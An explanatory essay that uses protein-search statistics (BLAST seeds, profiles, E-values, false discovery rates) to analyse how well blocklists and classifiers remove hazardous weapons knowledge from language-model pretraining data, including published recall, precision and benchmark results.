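Adding the two columns gives a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%, matching the published figures. The blocklist missed the same 194 or so documents in each test set, and none of them could have been a web page.

Llama 3.3 70B labelled only 13.4% of the added pages as on target, and 11.4% of the whole sample of about 75,000 web pages. If that sample is typical, the blocklist's precision on real web text was around 11%, far below either published figure.

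If 11.4% of the 34.5 million escalated documents were on target, the blocklist caught roughly 3.9 million on-target documents, nearly 1% of the corpus. This share is much higher than the one in a million used as an example earlier because the target here is a broad, fairly harmless subject rather than instructions for a weapon. The less strict classifier removed a similar share, 0.94%, but this is weak confirmation because the classifier was trained partly on the same Llama labels.

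The number of documents the blocklist missed depends on its recall for web pages, which nobody measured. It would have missed about 80,000 documents at 98% recall and nearly a million at 80%, and the published tests are consistent with either recall.

The figure of 98.02% on papers and rewrites is still informative, because the test papers were not among those that supplied the terms, and the researchers kept every rewrite in the same group as its source. It shows that terms taken from 15,231 papers also appear in nearly all the other papers in the collection. If the blocklist had failed this test, it would probably have been useless elsewhere.

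But the test is an easy one, because all the papers came from the same collection, on the same subjects and from the same database of biomedical literature. Scientific papers are also long and full of technical terms, so two of those terms are more likely to appear in a paper than in a typical web page, just as a seed is more likely to appear in a longer stretch of DNA. Good results on this test may not carry over to other kinds of text. Brown and colleagues' non-coding pattern, for example, was the best of its kind on the matches it was designed for but mediocre on others.

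O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers may struggle with other kinds of text. They tried to counter this with the rewrites and the web pages labelled by Llama, and by including texts on computer security, economics, physics, chemistry and law as examples of documents to keep.

All three make the classifier's training more varied, and the rewrites also make the blocklist's test somewhat harder. None of them changes which documents reach the classifier. The blocklist's terms came only from the original papers, and every labelled web page had already passed the blocklist.

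Models trained on the filtered text knew much less about the subject, which suggests that the filter caught a lot of what mattered. This result supports the researchers' general conclusion better than the 98% figure does, but recall can't be calculated from it.

### Multiplying recalls

When a document has to pass two stages before a filter removes it, both stages can lose it. The overall recall is:

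R = R₁ × R₂

Here R₁ is the share of hazardous documents that the blocklist escalates, and R₂ is the share of those that the classifier flags. If R₁ is 98% and R₂ is 95%, the filter removes 93.1% of the hazardous documents. Losses build up quickly as stages are added, so three stages that each catch 95% of the hazardous documents reaching them have a combined recall of 86%.

The formula is always correct if R₂ is measured only on documents that passed the first stage. People often instead have the classifier's recall from a separate test on all kinds of hazardous documents. Multiplying by that number assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes.

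Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous documents, and the blocklist and the classifier would each find 900 of them if used alone. If their errors are independent, the filter removes 810 (90% of 900). If both miss the same 100 documents, the filter removes 900, because the classifier catches every hazardous document the blocklist flags. If they miss completely different documents, it removes 800.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect when a filter removes a document that either search flags. This table shows the combined recall of two searches that each find 90%:

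| Documents the two searches miss | Both must flag a document | Either one can flag it |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones | 90% | 90% |
| Unrelated ones | 81% | 99% |
| Completely different ones | 80% | 100% |

Two searches that each find 90% of the hazardous documents would together find 99% if their misses were independent, but only 90% if they missed the same documents. The second search helps most if it misses different documents from the first, but two filters trained on the same examples may well miss the same ones.

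The 1997 version of BLAST could recognise that two proteins were related by finding either of two matching stretches, whereas the original program sometimes needed both. Related proteins often match in separate stretches, with a gap between them where one protein has gained or lost some letters. The original program treated the stretches as separate matches, so when neither was convincing alone, it had to find both. If it misses each stretch with probability P, it misses at least one with probability 2P − P². To keep that below 5%, P can be no more than about 2.5%.

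Altschul and colleagues made BLAST extend matches across gaps, so that finding either of two matching stretches would lead it to the other. BLAST then missed a relationship only if it missed both stretches, which happens with probability P² if it misses each with probability P. Even with P as high as 22%, it would miss only about 5% of such relationships, so they could use a less sensitive and much faster first pass.

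Their calculation assumes that BLAST misses the two stretches independently. If it always misses both or neither, a P of 22% means losing 22% of the relationships instead of 5%. This could happen with a family like the globins, whose changes are spread evenly along the chain, leaving few good seeds anywhere.

Multiplying recalls from different kinds of document is a more basic mistake. The 98.02% recall for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist is for papers and rewrites of papers. The web pages they labelled could provide a recall for the classifier on web text, and this would be the right kind of R₂ because all of these pages had passed the blocklist. But R₁ for web pages is missing, and using 98.02% in its place would give a product that applies to neither papers nor web pages.

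Even if R₁, the blocklist's recall, is unknown, it is an upper limit on the recall of the whole filter, because the classifier can't flag a document it never receives. Improving the classifier or giving it more compute can't raise that limit.

### No exact search to compare with

BLAST's designers could measure their R₁ because they had a slow method that examined everything. They ran the full calculation on whole protein families and counted the matches that BLAST had missed. Without that calculation, they would have seen the 135 moderate globin matches that BLAST found but not the 43 it missed, and they would have had no reason to doubt the random model, which predicted a loss of 24.

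This comparison isn't possible for text. Exact alignment works because biologists can write down a formula for how well two sequences match, and a computer can then find the best match under that formula. No such formula exists for whether a document teaches something dangerous. Expert readers are the closest substitute, but they can't read hundreds of millions of documents, and they disagree about the difficult ones.

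Even in biology, common ancestry usually can't be verified from the sequences alone, as Brown and colleagues point out. Exact alignment finds every match that scores well, but some relatives have changed too much to score well. Comparing BLAST with exact alignment therefore shows which matches BLAST's seeds missed, but not which relatives the scoring method would have missed anyway.

Developers could make a similar, partial comparison by running the classifier on every document. This would identify the documents that the classifier would have removed but the blocklist didn't escalate. Classifying the escalated part of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus took about 0.2% as much compute as training the model. If the other documents are about as long, classifying the whole corpus would have taken about 2.6%.

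Running the classifier on documents that the blocklist let through still wouldn't show how many hazardous ones there were, because the classifier also makes mistakes. It is least tested on this kind of document, since every web page in its training and test data contained at least two blocklist terms, while the 375 million documents that the blocklist let through each contained fewer than two.

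## Hazardous text that does not resemble the known examples

Seeds account for only some of the matches a protein search misses. Even a program that compares every letter of two related proteins can fail to detect the relationship, because evolution has replaced so many letters that the pair scores no better than two unrelated proteins. A text filter can similarly miss a page that teaches something dangerous in wording unlike any of its designers' examples.

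Biologists have measured how many distant homologs their programs miss. These are proteins that share an ancestor but have very different amino acid sequences. They exist because a protein's function depends mostly on the three-dimensional shape into which its chain of amino acids folds, and very different chains can fold into nearly the same shape. *SCOP, Structural Classification of Proteins Database* (1998), a paper on a catalogue of protein shapes, gives the example of globins that have similar shapes and functions but share only 15% of their amino acids. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests by their similarity to known hazardous sequences, so they may miss distant homologs too.

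### Testing a search against protein shapes

To measure how many related proteins a sequence-comparison program misses, researchers need a list of the true relatives. In the 1990s, biologists had found nearly all the known relatives by comparing sequences, so testing a program against them was circular. *Assessing sequence comparison methods with reliable structurally identified distant evolutionary relationships* (Brenner, Chothia and Hubbard, 1998) instead used the SCOP catalogue, which experts had compiled largely by looking at the shapes of proteins. It therefore included relatives whose sequences no longer looked alike.

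The test used 1,323 sequences, chosen so that no two were very similar. They form 874,503 pairs, of which only 4,522 were true relatives. The researchers ranked the pairs by score and counted the true and false pairs above each threshold. When they allowed one false pair for every hundred queries, or 13 in all, the best program found 18% of the true pairs.

That is about 814 pairs found and 3,708 missed. Precision was about 98%, so a user who looked only at the results would have had little reason to suspect how many pairs were missing.

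The best program, SSEARCH, compares the sequences in full, without seeds. It took about 25 times as long as BLAST, yet a later version of BLAST found almost as many relatives. Most of the missed relatives were therefore missed because of how the programs scored matches, and more computing time could not have recovered them.

The programs mostly missed the most distant relatives. Brenner and colleagues report that they found only half of the relatives that were 20 to 30% identical, and did much better above 30%. But percentage identity alone is a poor guide to whether two proteins are related. *SCOP, Structural Classification of Proteins Database* mentions two unrelated proteins that were 39% identical over 64 letters, while some related globins are far less similar.

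### The twilight zone

Lowering the threshold would find more related proteins, but it quickly adds far more unrelated ones. Biologists call the range from about 20 to 35% sequence identity the twilight zone. *Twilight zone of protein sequence alignments* (Rost, 1999) compared 792 proteins with 5,646 others of known structure, producing about 1.7 million alignments. Lowering the threshold from 30% identity to 20% multiplied the number of pairs with similar structures by 5 and the number with different structures by 200.

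Suppose a search returns 90 true matches and 10 false ones. If relaxing the threshold increased true matches 5-fold and false ones 200-fold, the search would return 450 true matches and 2,000 false ones, and its precision would fall from 90% to 18%.

Short matches cause much of the trouble. If 10 letters out of 16 match, the stretch is over 60% identical, but this says almost nothing about whether the proteins have similar shapes. Rost therefore drew a cut-off that depends on the length of the match, L:

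minimum identity (%) = 480 × L^(−0.32 × (1 + e^(−L/1000)))

A match of 16 letters must be about 83% identical to pass the threshold, one of 100 letters about 29%, and one of 300 letters about 20%. Of the pairs above the threshold, 56% had similar structures. Increasing the threshold by five percentage points raised that share to 99% but excluded more pairs with similar structures.

Even a very loose cut-off for sequence similarity would miss most of what biologists are looking for. Proteins with similar structures have the same amino acid at only about 8 to 10% of positions on average, which is well below the "twilight zone" where sequence comparison becomes unreliable.

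Earlier researchers were too optimistic about this range because they tested on too little data. In a set of about 1,000 aligned pairs, 98% of those at 30% identity had similar structures. In Rost's set, which was about a thousand times larger, 11% did. Both figures ignore the length of the match. Researchers may make the same mistake with text filters, since they test them on tens of thousands of documents and then use them on hundreds of millions.

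### Searching with a family of examples

One remedy is to search in steps. Protein A may look nothing like protein C, but both may resemble protein B, so a second search starting from B can connect them. *SCOP, Structural Classification of Proteins Database* reports that repeating the search from each result found about 70% more relationships at the same error rate. Rost gained much less from this method. About 80% of the links were correct even at 20% sequence identity, but they included fewer than one in a thousand of the true pairs. This may be because Rost accepted only fairly close relatives as intermediates.

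PSI-BLAST, which Altschul and colleagues introduced with the 1997 version of BLAST, combines the relatives into a single query. It works in rounds:

1. It runs an ordinary search and lines up the strongest matches with the query.
2. It counts how often each letter occurs at each position and turns the counts into a table of scores, called a profile.
3. It searches the database again with the profile, adds the new matches and repeats.

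In simplified form, the score for finding letter a at position i is:

score = log₂(qᵢ(a) / p(a))

Here qᵢ(a) is how often the letter occurs at that position in the family, and p(a) is how often it occurs in proteins generally. If a letter makes up 1% of all proteins but 80% of the family at one position, it scores 6.3 points there. The same letter scores zero at a position where it is as common in the family as in proteins generally. An ordinary BLAST search scores a pair of letters the same way wherever it occurs, so it doesn't distinguish positions that stay the same across the family from positions that vary.

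A hidden Markov model is a profile that also records where members of the family tend to gain or lose letters. Researchers can use such a model to search a database of sequences. They can also compare two models, which finds still more distant relatives.

Both kinds of profile can raise recall enormously. Pearson, Li and Lopez (2016), in *Query-seeded iterative sequence similarity searching improves selectivity 5–20-fold*, searched a set of 597,753 proteins with 100 difficult queries, each an unusual member of its family. These are the averages over the 100 queries:

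| Method | Rounds | Recall | Highest false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-BLAST | 1 | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| PSI-BLAST | 5 | 88.3% | 3.2% |
| PSI-BLAST | 10 | 91.6% | 6.5% |
| Hidden Markov model | 1 | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 5 | 89.6% | 2.3% |
| Hidden Markov model | 10 | 93.0% | 3.6% |

The false discovery rate is the share of reported matches that are false. The gain is unusually large because these queries did so badly in the first round. Pearson and colleagues say PSI-BLAST usually finds two or three times as many relatives as a single search.

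The recall of about 90% is also not comparable with the 18% in Brenner and colleagues' test. The list of true relatives used to calculate the 90% came from Pfam, a database that itself uses hidden Markov models to sort proteins into families. Relatives too distant for such a model to recognise are likely to be missing from the list, so failing to find them doesn't lower the measured recall.

### Profile drift

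Most of the false matches in the table come from what biologists call profile drift. Once a profile includes an unrelated protein, the next round also finds that protein's relatives, and these pull the profile further from the original family.

Errors in an iterative profile search often begin with a match that is correct but too long. Many proteins consist of several domains, sections that fold separately and that evolution has combined in different ways. An alignment may start in a domain that both proteins share and run on into a neighbouring domain that they don't. The profile then includes part of the neighbouring domain, and the next round returns proteins that contain that domain but not the shared one.

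In one family of respiratory enzymes, PSI-BLAST had found 98% of the 2,761 true relatives by the second round, with 15 false matches. A search with a hidden Markov model returned its first false matches in round three, 217 of them, and 1,541 in round four. After ten rounds, each of the standard methods had about 1,700 false matches. Nearly all the matches added in the extra rounds were false because very few true relatives were left to find.

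The averages don't show how unevenly false matches were spread across the 100 queries. Half of the queries produced none in five rounds of PSI-BLAST. The test also made drift more likely, because Pearson and colleagues had placed each query between stretches of random letters to see how far alignments would extend into them.

The researchers reduced drift by keeping the profile closer to the original query. Where a newly found relative lacked some of the query's letters, they filled the gaps with those letters before building the profile. With one search program, this cut the highest false discovery rate after ten rounds from 3.2% to 0.2%, while recall fell from 89.3% to 86.3%. In the family of respiratory enzymes, it left 24 false matches instead of about 1,700. Making the threshold for admitting new sequences 20 times stricter worked less well, because it lost more relatives and did little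 to stop alignments from extending too far.

Pearson and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because they think false matches threaten a repeated search more than missed matches do. A developer filtering for hazards might prefer the extra three points of recall, at least if there were still few false matches.

### Searching by shape and by embedding

A protein's shape changes more slowly than its sequence as it evolves, so comparing shapes can reveal relatives that no profile finds. Biologists knew too few shapes for this to help much until 2021, when AI programs such as AlphaFold2 began to predict most proteins' shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods* (Sahakyan, Mutz et al., 2025) describes a search of the predicted shapes that found 100 distant relationships and connected 35 groups of proteins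 of unknown function to families that biologists had already studied.

Foldseek compares protein shapes by writing each one as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. Each letter describes how one part of the protein chain is positioned relative to its nearest neighbour in space. Fast methods for comparing sequences then work on shapes too. Foldseek is tens of thousands of times faster than older programs and only slightly less accurate.

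Another approach represents each protein as an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a protein language model. The model learns from millions of sequences to give related proteins similar embeddings, and a search looks for the embeddings closest to that of the query protein. One such tool, pLM-BLAST, is about as sensitive as comparing two profiles, but the user doesn't have to collect a family of related proteins first.

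These methods fail in new ways. Some simple shapes have evolved more than once, so two proteins can look alike without being related, and Sahakyan and colleagues say there is no general way to tell such cases from true relatives. Protein language models work well on large, well-studied families but often fail on isolated proteins and little-studied groups. Similarly, AlphaFold2 uses a protein's known relatives to predict its shape and is usually inaccurate when there are few. The new methods are therefore least dependable on some of the proteins that older methods struggle with.

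### The same knowledge in different words

Texts on the same subject can differ widely in form and wording. A manual, a lecture and a long forum discussion could all explain the same watch repair. A translation would change nearly every word, and a hobbyist might use everyday language where a watchmaker would use trade terms.

A blocklist depends directly on vocabulary, while a trained classifier learns from many examples which features matter. O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier on 198,184 documents. Because it started as a language model, it may also have had some ability to recognize different words with similar meanings. But a classifier can learn only from the variety in its examples, and theirs were mostly scientific papers. The corpus was English web text, so the results provide little evidence of how the filter would perform in other languages.

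Adding a classifier's own finds to its training examples for more variety could cause something like profile drift. A page on watch repair might also discuss auctions, and a watch-repair classifier trained on the whole page could start to flag auction catalogues. O'Brien and colleagues had a separate language model label the web pages, so the classifier doesn't train on its own finds, although the labelling model's mistakes can still get into the training data.

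Distribution shift occurs when a model is applied to data that differ from the data it was trained or tested on. Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic is probably an example in hazard filtering, and a useful one because they then trained models on the filtered text.

### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six classification methods of five basic kinds, some of them in more than one version:

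| Kind of classifier | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, judges it | Low enough to scan the whole corpus |
| Prompted | A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checks it against a written description of harmful content | Too high to scan the whole corpus |
| Holdout loss | Two versions of a large model, one specialised in harmful text, try to predict it | Also high |
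| FastText | A simple model adds up evidence from words and pairs of neighbouring words | Far lower than the small language model |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely it mentions names on a list | Lowest |

The holdout-loss method flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better than the ordinary model does. Averaged over the document's tokens, this amounts to:

score = log(probability under the specialised model / probability under the ordinary model)

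Protein profiles use the same kind of score, which compares how likely a letter is in the family with how likely it is in general. But a simple profile treats each position separately, while a language model takes the preceding text into account.

On the synthetic documents described earlier, the prompted classifier scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Chen and colleagues left the named-entity method out of this comparison because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

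These F1 scores don't show which classifier missed fewer hazardous documents, even among the synthetic ones. An F1 of 0.96 is compatible with a recall anywhere from 92% to 100%, depending on precision, and an F1 of 0.94 with a recall from 89% to 100%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers built three filters around the fine-tuned classifier. The first used only that classifier, the second also flagged documents with many of the listed names, and the third added the prompted classifier as a second step. The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

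### What filtering did to the models

The fine-tuned classifier worked best on its own. At the threshold the researchers chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the margin above guessing remained:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filter therefore removed about a third of the margin. Each accuracy has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points. Accuracy on general knowledge, science and mathematics did not fall significantly, and neither did the model's ability to predict prose and code, though the mathematics results were noisy at other thresholds.

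The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so a reduction of a third is a small absolute change. If both models knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers (33.7% accuracy) and the filtered model knew about 8% (30.8% accuracy). The experiment is weaker evidence about larger models, which may know much more and may learn it from different documents. The reduction also doesn't show that the filter found a third of the harmful text, because a model's score need not fall in proportion to the number of documents removed.

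Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier was already catching most of the documents that contained those names, which would mean that the two searches miss the same documents.

Adding the prompted classifier removed the benefit, and the score on the harmful questions rose slightly above the unfiltered model's. The rise may be noise, since it was only 0.4 points of accuracy, nearly 5% of the original margin over guessing.

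### Why the best test score did not help

The earlier explanation, that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, is plausible even though the synthetic test and the final exam were both based on WMDP questions. The harmful test documents were direct answers to those questions, written by a language model, whereas the trained models had learned from the papers, web pages and other documents in the corpus. A classifier could easily recognise the direct answers and still miss the same information spread through a long page about something else.

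Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm may be hard to describe fully in a written prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples. But the prompted classifier beat the fine-tuned one on the synthetic documents, so if the written description was inadequate, that mattered only on real text. The two explanations may therefore describe the same failure, in which the description covered the obvious cases in the test but not the less obvious ones in the corpus.

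The prompted classifier may also have followed its instructions correctly. WMDP questions are deliberately less dangerous than the knowledge they stand in for, and a model can learn many of the answers from ordinary science. A classifier prompted to look for harmful content could reasonably leave a page of background biology unflagged, even if that page helps a model answer WMDP questions. In that case, the result would not show that the classifier was bad at finding dangerous text.

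If the prompted classifier could only clear documents that the fine-tuned classifier had flagged, as in O'Brien and colleagues' filter, then at any given threshold the two together would have removed less text than the fine-tuned classifier alone. That could explain a weaker effect, but losing the whole effect would mean that the prompted classifier had cleared most of the documents from which the models were learning the answers.

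Experts could help separate these explanations by reading a sample of the documents that the fine-tuned classifier flagged and the prompted one cleared. If they judged many of these documents dangerous, the prompted classifier had failed on real text. If they found mostly harmless science, the mismatch between the instructions and the exam was the more likely problem. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged text, but they don't report separately checking the documents on which the classifiers disagreed.

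## Chance matches, false alarms and thresholds

Loosening a search to catch distant matches also lets in more false ones, so whoever runs it has to decide how good a match must be to count as evidence. Since 1990, biologists have had a formula for how often unrelated sequences would match equally well by chance. Developers of text filters have no such formula and mostly choose thresholds by trying a few and looking at the results.

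### E-values

Suppose a protein search returns a match that scores 70. That score means little until the biologist knows how many chances the unrelated proteins in the database had to reach it. Karlin and Altschul (1990), in *Methods for assessing the statistical significance of molecular sequence features*, worked this out for random sequences, in which each letter turns up independently at a fixed frequency. BLAST uses their result in this form:

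E = K m n e^(−λS)

- E is the E-value, the average number of matches scoring S or more that random sequences of the same lengths would produce.
- m is the number of letters in the query and n the number in the whole database. Their product is roughly the number of places where a match could begin.
- S is the score of the match.
- λ (lambda) sets how quickly chance matches become rarer as the score rises.
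- K is a constant that adjusts the size of the search. Like λ, it depends on the scoring system and on how common each letter is.

To find λ, let pᵢ be the frequency of letter i and sᵢⱼ the score for pairing letter i with letter j. Then λ is the positive solution of this equation, where the sum runs over every pair of letters:

Σ pᵢ pⱼ e^(λsᵢⱼ) = 1

A solution exists if some pairs score above zero and the average score of a random pair is below zero. If the average were above zero, longer matches would tend to score higher, and the best match would usually be the whole sequence.

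In a simple DNA example, the four letters are equally common, a matching pair scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1. Random letters match a quarter of the time, so the equation becomes ¼e^λ + ¾e^(−λ) = 1, which gives e^λ = 3. Each extra point of score therefore makes a chance match three times rarer.

For proteins, *Optimal neighborhood indexing for protein similarity search* gives a λ of 0.320 and a K of 0.139 for one scoring system. With those values, a 250-letter query and a match that scores 70, the formula gives:

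| Letters in the database | Expected chance matches this good (E) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0065 | 0.6% |
| 100 million | 0.65 | 48% |
| 10 billion | 65 | Nearly 100% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−E), because the number of chance matches follows a Poisson distribution. The two proteins and their score are the same in every row, but the match would be convincing in the smallest database and worthless as evidence in the largest.

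A match in a database 100 times larger needs ln(100)/λ more points, or about 14, to have the same E-value. True relatives that score 75 would pass in the smallest database but fail in the next, so a biologist who keeps the E-value cutoff fixed loses recall as the database grows.

Search results also go out of date as the database grows. *iBLAST* (Dash, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches only the sequences added since the last search and corrects the earlier E-values. For protein searches, it multiplies each earlier E-value by the ratio of the new database size to the old.

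### When the chance model is wrong

Real proteins aren't random strings of letters. Karlin and Altschul call their random model "only a reference standard" and think it works best for showing that chance alone could explain a match.

*A BLAST from the past* (Lu, Noble and Keich, 2024) tested E-values by shuffling the letters of a protein up to a million times and searching with each shuffled version. A shuffled protein has no real relatives, so its best match is due to chance. If the E-values were accurate, about 5% of these searches would have returned a match with an E-value of 0.05 or less. In one set-up, 11% did. In another, about 39% should have returned a match with an E-value of 0.5 or less, but only 1.3% did.

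Both of those set-ups used scoring tables other than BLAST's default. With the default table the errors were smaller, and one query produced 6.1% where the formula predicts about 5%. But small errors in the model can still have large effects because λ is in the exponent. *Island method for estimating the statistical significance of profile-profile alignment scores* found that changing λ by 10% changed the E-value of a borderline match between two profiles more than 16-fold.

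Lu and colleagues propose searching with 50 shuffled copies of each query and comparing the real score with the best scores of the copies. This takes about 50 times as long, but the biologist doesn't have to rely on precomputed values of λ and K. In a test with the program SSEARCH, the method also found 3% more true relatives than E-values did at the same nominal cut-off.

### The false discovery rate

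A biologist who searches with thousands of proteins will get some false matches at any useful threshold. The usual aim is then to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported matches that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which carries the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1995. It starts from p-values, where a match's p-value is the probability that an unrelated sequence would score at least as well. For m matches and a target rate q:

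1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with a limit of k × q / m.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and report that match and every match above it.

Here are eight invented p-values with a target rate of 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01250 | Yes | Yes |
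| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01875 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.02500 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.03750 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.04375 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.05000 | No | No |

The third match exceeds its own limit, but the procedure reports it because the fourth is within its limit. If all eight matches were false, we would expect about 8 × 0.023 = 0.18 of them to have a p-value of 0.023 or less. Four matches do, and 0.18 is under 5% of four, so the procedure reports all four.

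Reporting every match with a p-value below 0.05 would have added the fifth. A stricter rule, which limits the probability of even one false match to below 5%, would have kept only the first.

The basic guarantee holds when the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. A more cautious version, which Lu and colleagues suggest for protein searches, allows any kind of dependence. For eight tests, it divides every limit by about 2.7 and would report only the first match here.

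Matches in a database full of near-copies are not independent of one another. Lu and colleagues imagine a search that returns 40 matches where chance predicts 10. The surplus does not show that about 30 are real, because one chance match to a protein with dozens of close relatives in the database could produce it. A web corpus with many copies of the same page has the same problem.

### Decoys

Biologists can also estimate false matches without a formula, by adding sequences to the database that they know are wrong. These decoys are usually real sequences with their letters reversed or shuffled, which preserves their length and mix of letters. Any match to a decoy is false. If there are as many decoys as real sequences, and chance matches fall equally often on both, the number of decoy matches estimates the number of false matches to real sequences.

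Suppose a search returns 500 real sequences and 10 decoys above some threshold. The estimated false discovery rate is 10/500, or 2%. At a lower threshold, the search returns 600 real sequences and 60 decoys, a rate of 10%. About 50 of the 100 extra matches are false, and the biologist can decide whether to accept them to gain about 50 true ones.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the decoys resemble the wrong answers that really occur. FASTA, an alternative to BLAST, can calculate E-values from shuffled database sequences and has two methods for choosing which sequences to shuffle. When Lu and colleagues searched with shuffled copies of a 700-letter protein, 6.1% of the E-values were 0.05 or less with one method and 36% with the other.

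The harmless documents in a filter's test set serve a similar purpose to decoys, but they may not resemble the harmless documents in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged about half of the harmless documents in one test set, many of them biology papers, but only 8.42% of the whole pretraining corpus.

Neither decoys nor the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can measure how many true matches a search has missed. A filter that correctly flags only one document makes no false discoveries, but in the example corpus it would miss the other 8,199 hazardous documents.

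### Eight million false alarms

In the earlier example, 8,200 of the corpus's 8.2 billion documents are hazardous. A filter with 98% recall that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents would find about 8,040 hazardous documents and miss about 160. It would also flag 8.2 million harmless ones, so its precision would be about 0.1% and its false discovery rate 99.9%.

Precision depends on the prevalence, π, as well as on the recall, R, and the false-positive rate, F, which is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags:

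precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

If 1% of the corpus were hazardous instead of one document in a million, the same filter would have 91% precision. A developer filtering for a broad target, such as everything related to dangerous biology, can therefore expect much higher precision than one looking only for weapons instructions.

To reach 50% precision at a prevalence of one in a million, a filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in a million. The invented searches A and B did so well earlier because their false-positive rates were about one in a million and one in ten million.

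Confirming a rate that low takes a very large test set. O'Brien and colleagues' larger test set has 19,521 harmless documents. Even if a filter flagged none of them, and they were a fair sample of the corpus, the filter's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.015% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 1.3 million false alarms on the example corpus.

Whether 8.2 million false alarms are a problem depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. For a biologist, each false match may waste laboratory time, so it makes sense to control the false discovery rate. A developer who deletes everything flagged loses only 0.1% of the corpus. Checking the flagged documents first, at ten seconds each, would take one person about 2.6 years of continuous work, a thousandth of the time needed to read the whole corpus.

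The deleted 0.1% won't be a random sample, though. If biomedical text made up 1% of the corpus (another invented figure) and all the false alarms fell there, the filter would delete a tenth of that text.

### How developers chose their thresholds

O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, the stricter of their two classifier thresholds, after little tuning because they wanted to avoid fitting the filter too closely to their test data. Raising the threshold to 0.5 kept about 2.6 million more documents in the final training mixture and lowered the share removed from about 5% to 2.02%. They released a model trained on the resulting data but left it out of their main experiments, so those experiments don't show whether the extra documents taught the model anything dangerous.

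Chen and colleagues chose a threshold by plotting how much dangerous and useful ability their models kept at different thresholds. They highlighted 0.939, where accuracy on the dangerous questions fell and no useful ability dropped significantly. This is a sensible method because ability is what matters, but it requires training a model for each threshold, and picking the best-looking point from noisy results tends to make the filter look better than it is. Rathi and Radford started with the threshold that had the highest F1, which requires only labelled text but has the weakness of F1 described in the first section.

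If a classifier's score really were the probability that a document is hazardous, developers could calculate the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the classifiers' scores were probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 would treat misses and false alarms as equally bad, and 0.0105 would treat a miss as 94 times worse than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 would treat a false alarm as 15 times worse than a miss, which would be an odd choice for a filter meant to keep weapons knowledge out of a model. The scores probably aren't probabilities, in which case the 0.939 and 0.0105 thresholds can't be compared, because they come from different classifiers.

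A classifier's score can overstate the chance that a document is on target, partly because of the mix of documents in its training data. About 34% of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier were on target. Suppose it learned to give accurate probabilities for that mix, so that a score of 0.5 meant even odds. In a corpus where only one document in a million is on target, a document with that score would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being on target.

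### What over-removal costs

O'Brien and colleagues concede that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. At the 0.0105 threshold, their two-stage filter removed documents such as a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Non-technical writing about COVID-19 was a common source of error.

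The models seem to have suffered little from losing such text. This table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, on MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects) and on average across four general tests, one of which is MMLU:

| Filter in main run | Filter in final stage | WMDP | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
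| Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Using the blocklist alone throughout lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the general average by half a point. Adding the classifier in the final stage roughly halved the number of documents removed there, and the general average rose above the unfiltered model's. But nearly all of that rise came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Without that test, the unfiltered model averages 59.0% and the filtered one 59.2%.

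The stricter final stage didn't clearly remove more dangerous knowledge either. Accuracy on these multiple-choice questions was slightly higher with the blocklist alone than with the classifier added. When the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options, accuracy was lower with the blocklist alone, at 24.4% against 26.8%. Each result comes from a single trained model, so differences this small could be noise.

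O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. To do this, they repeated a little of the remaining text and filled the gaps in the final mixture with scientific documents that the classifier had cleared. The experiment therefore measured how much replacing text harms a model, which may be less than the harm from deleting it when a developer has no good replacement.

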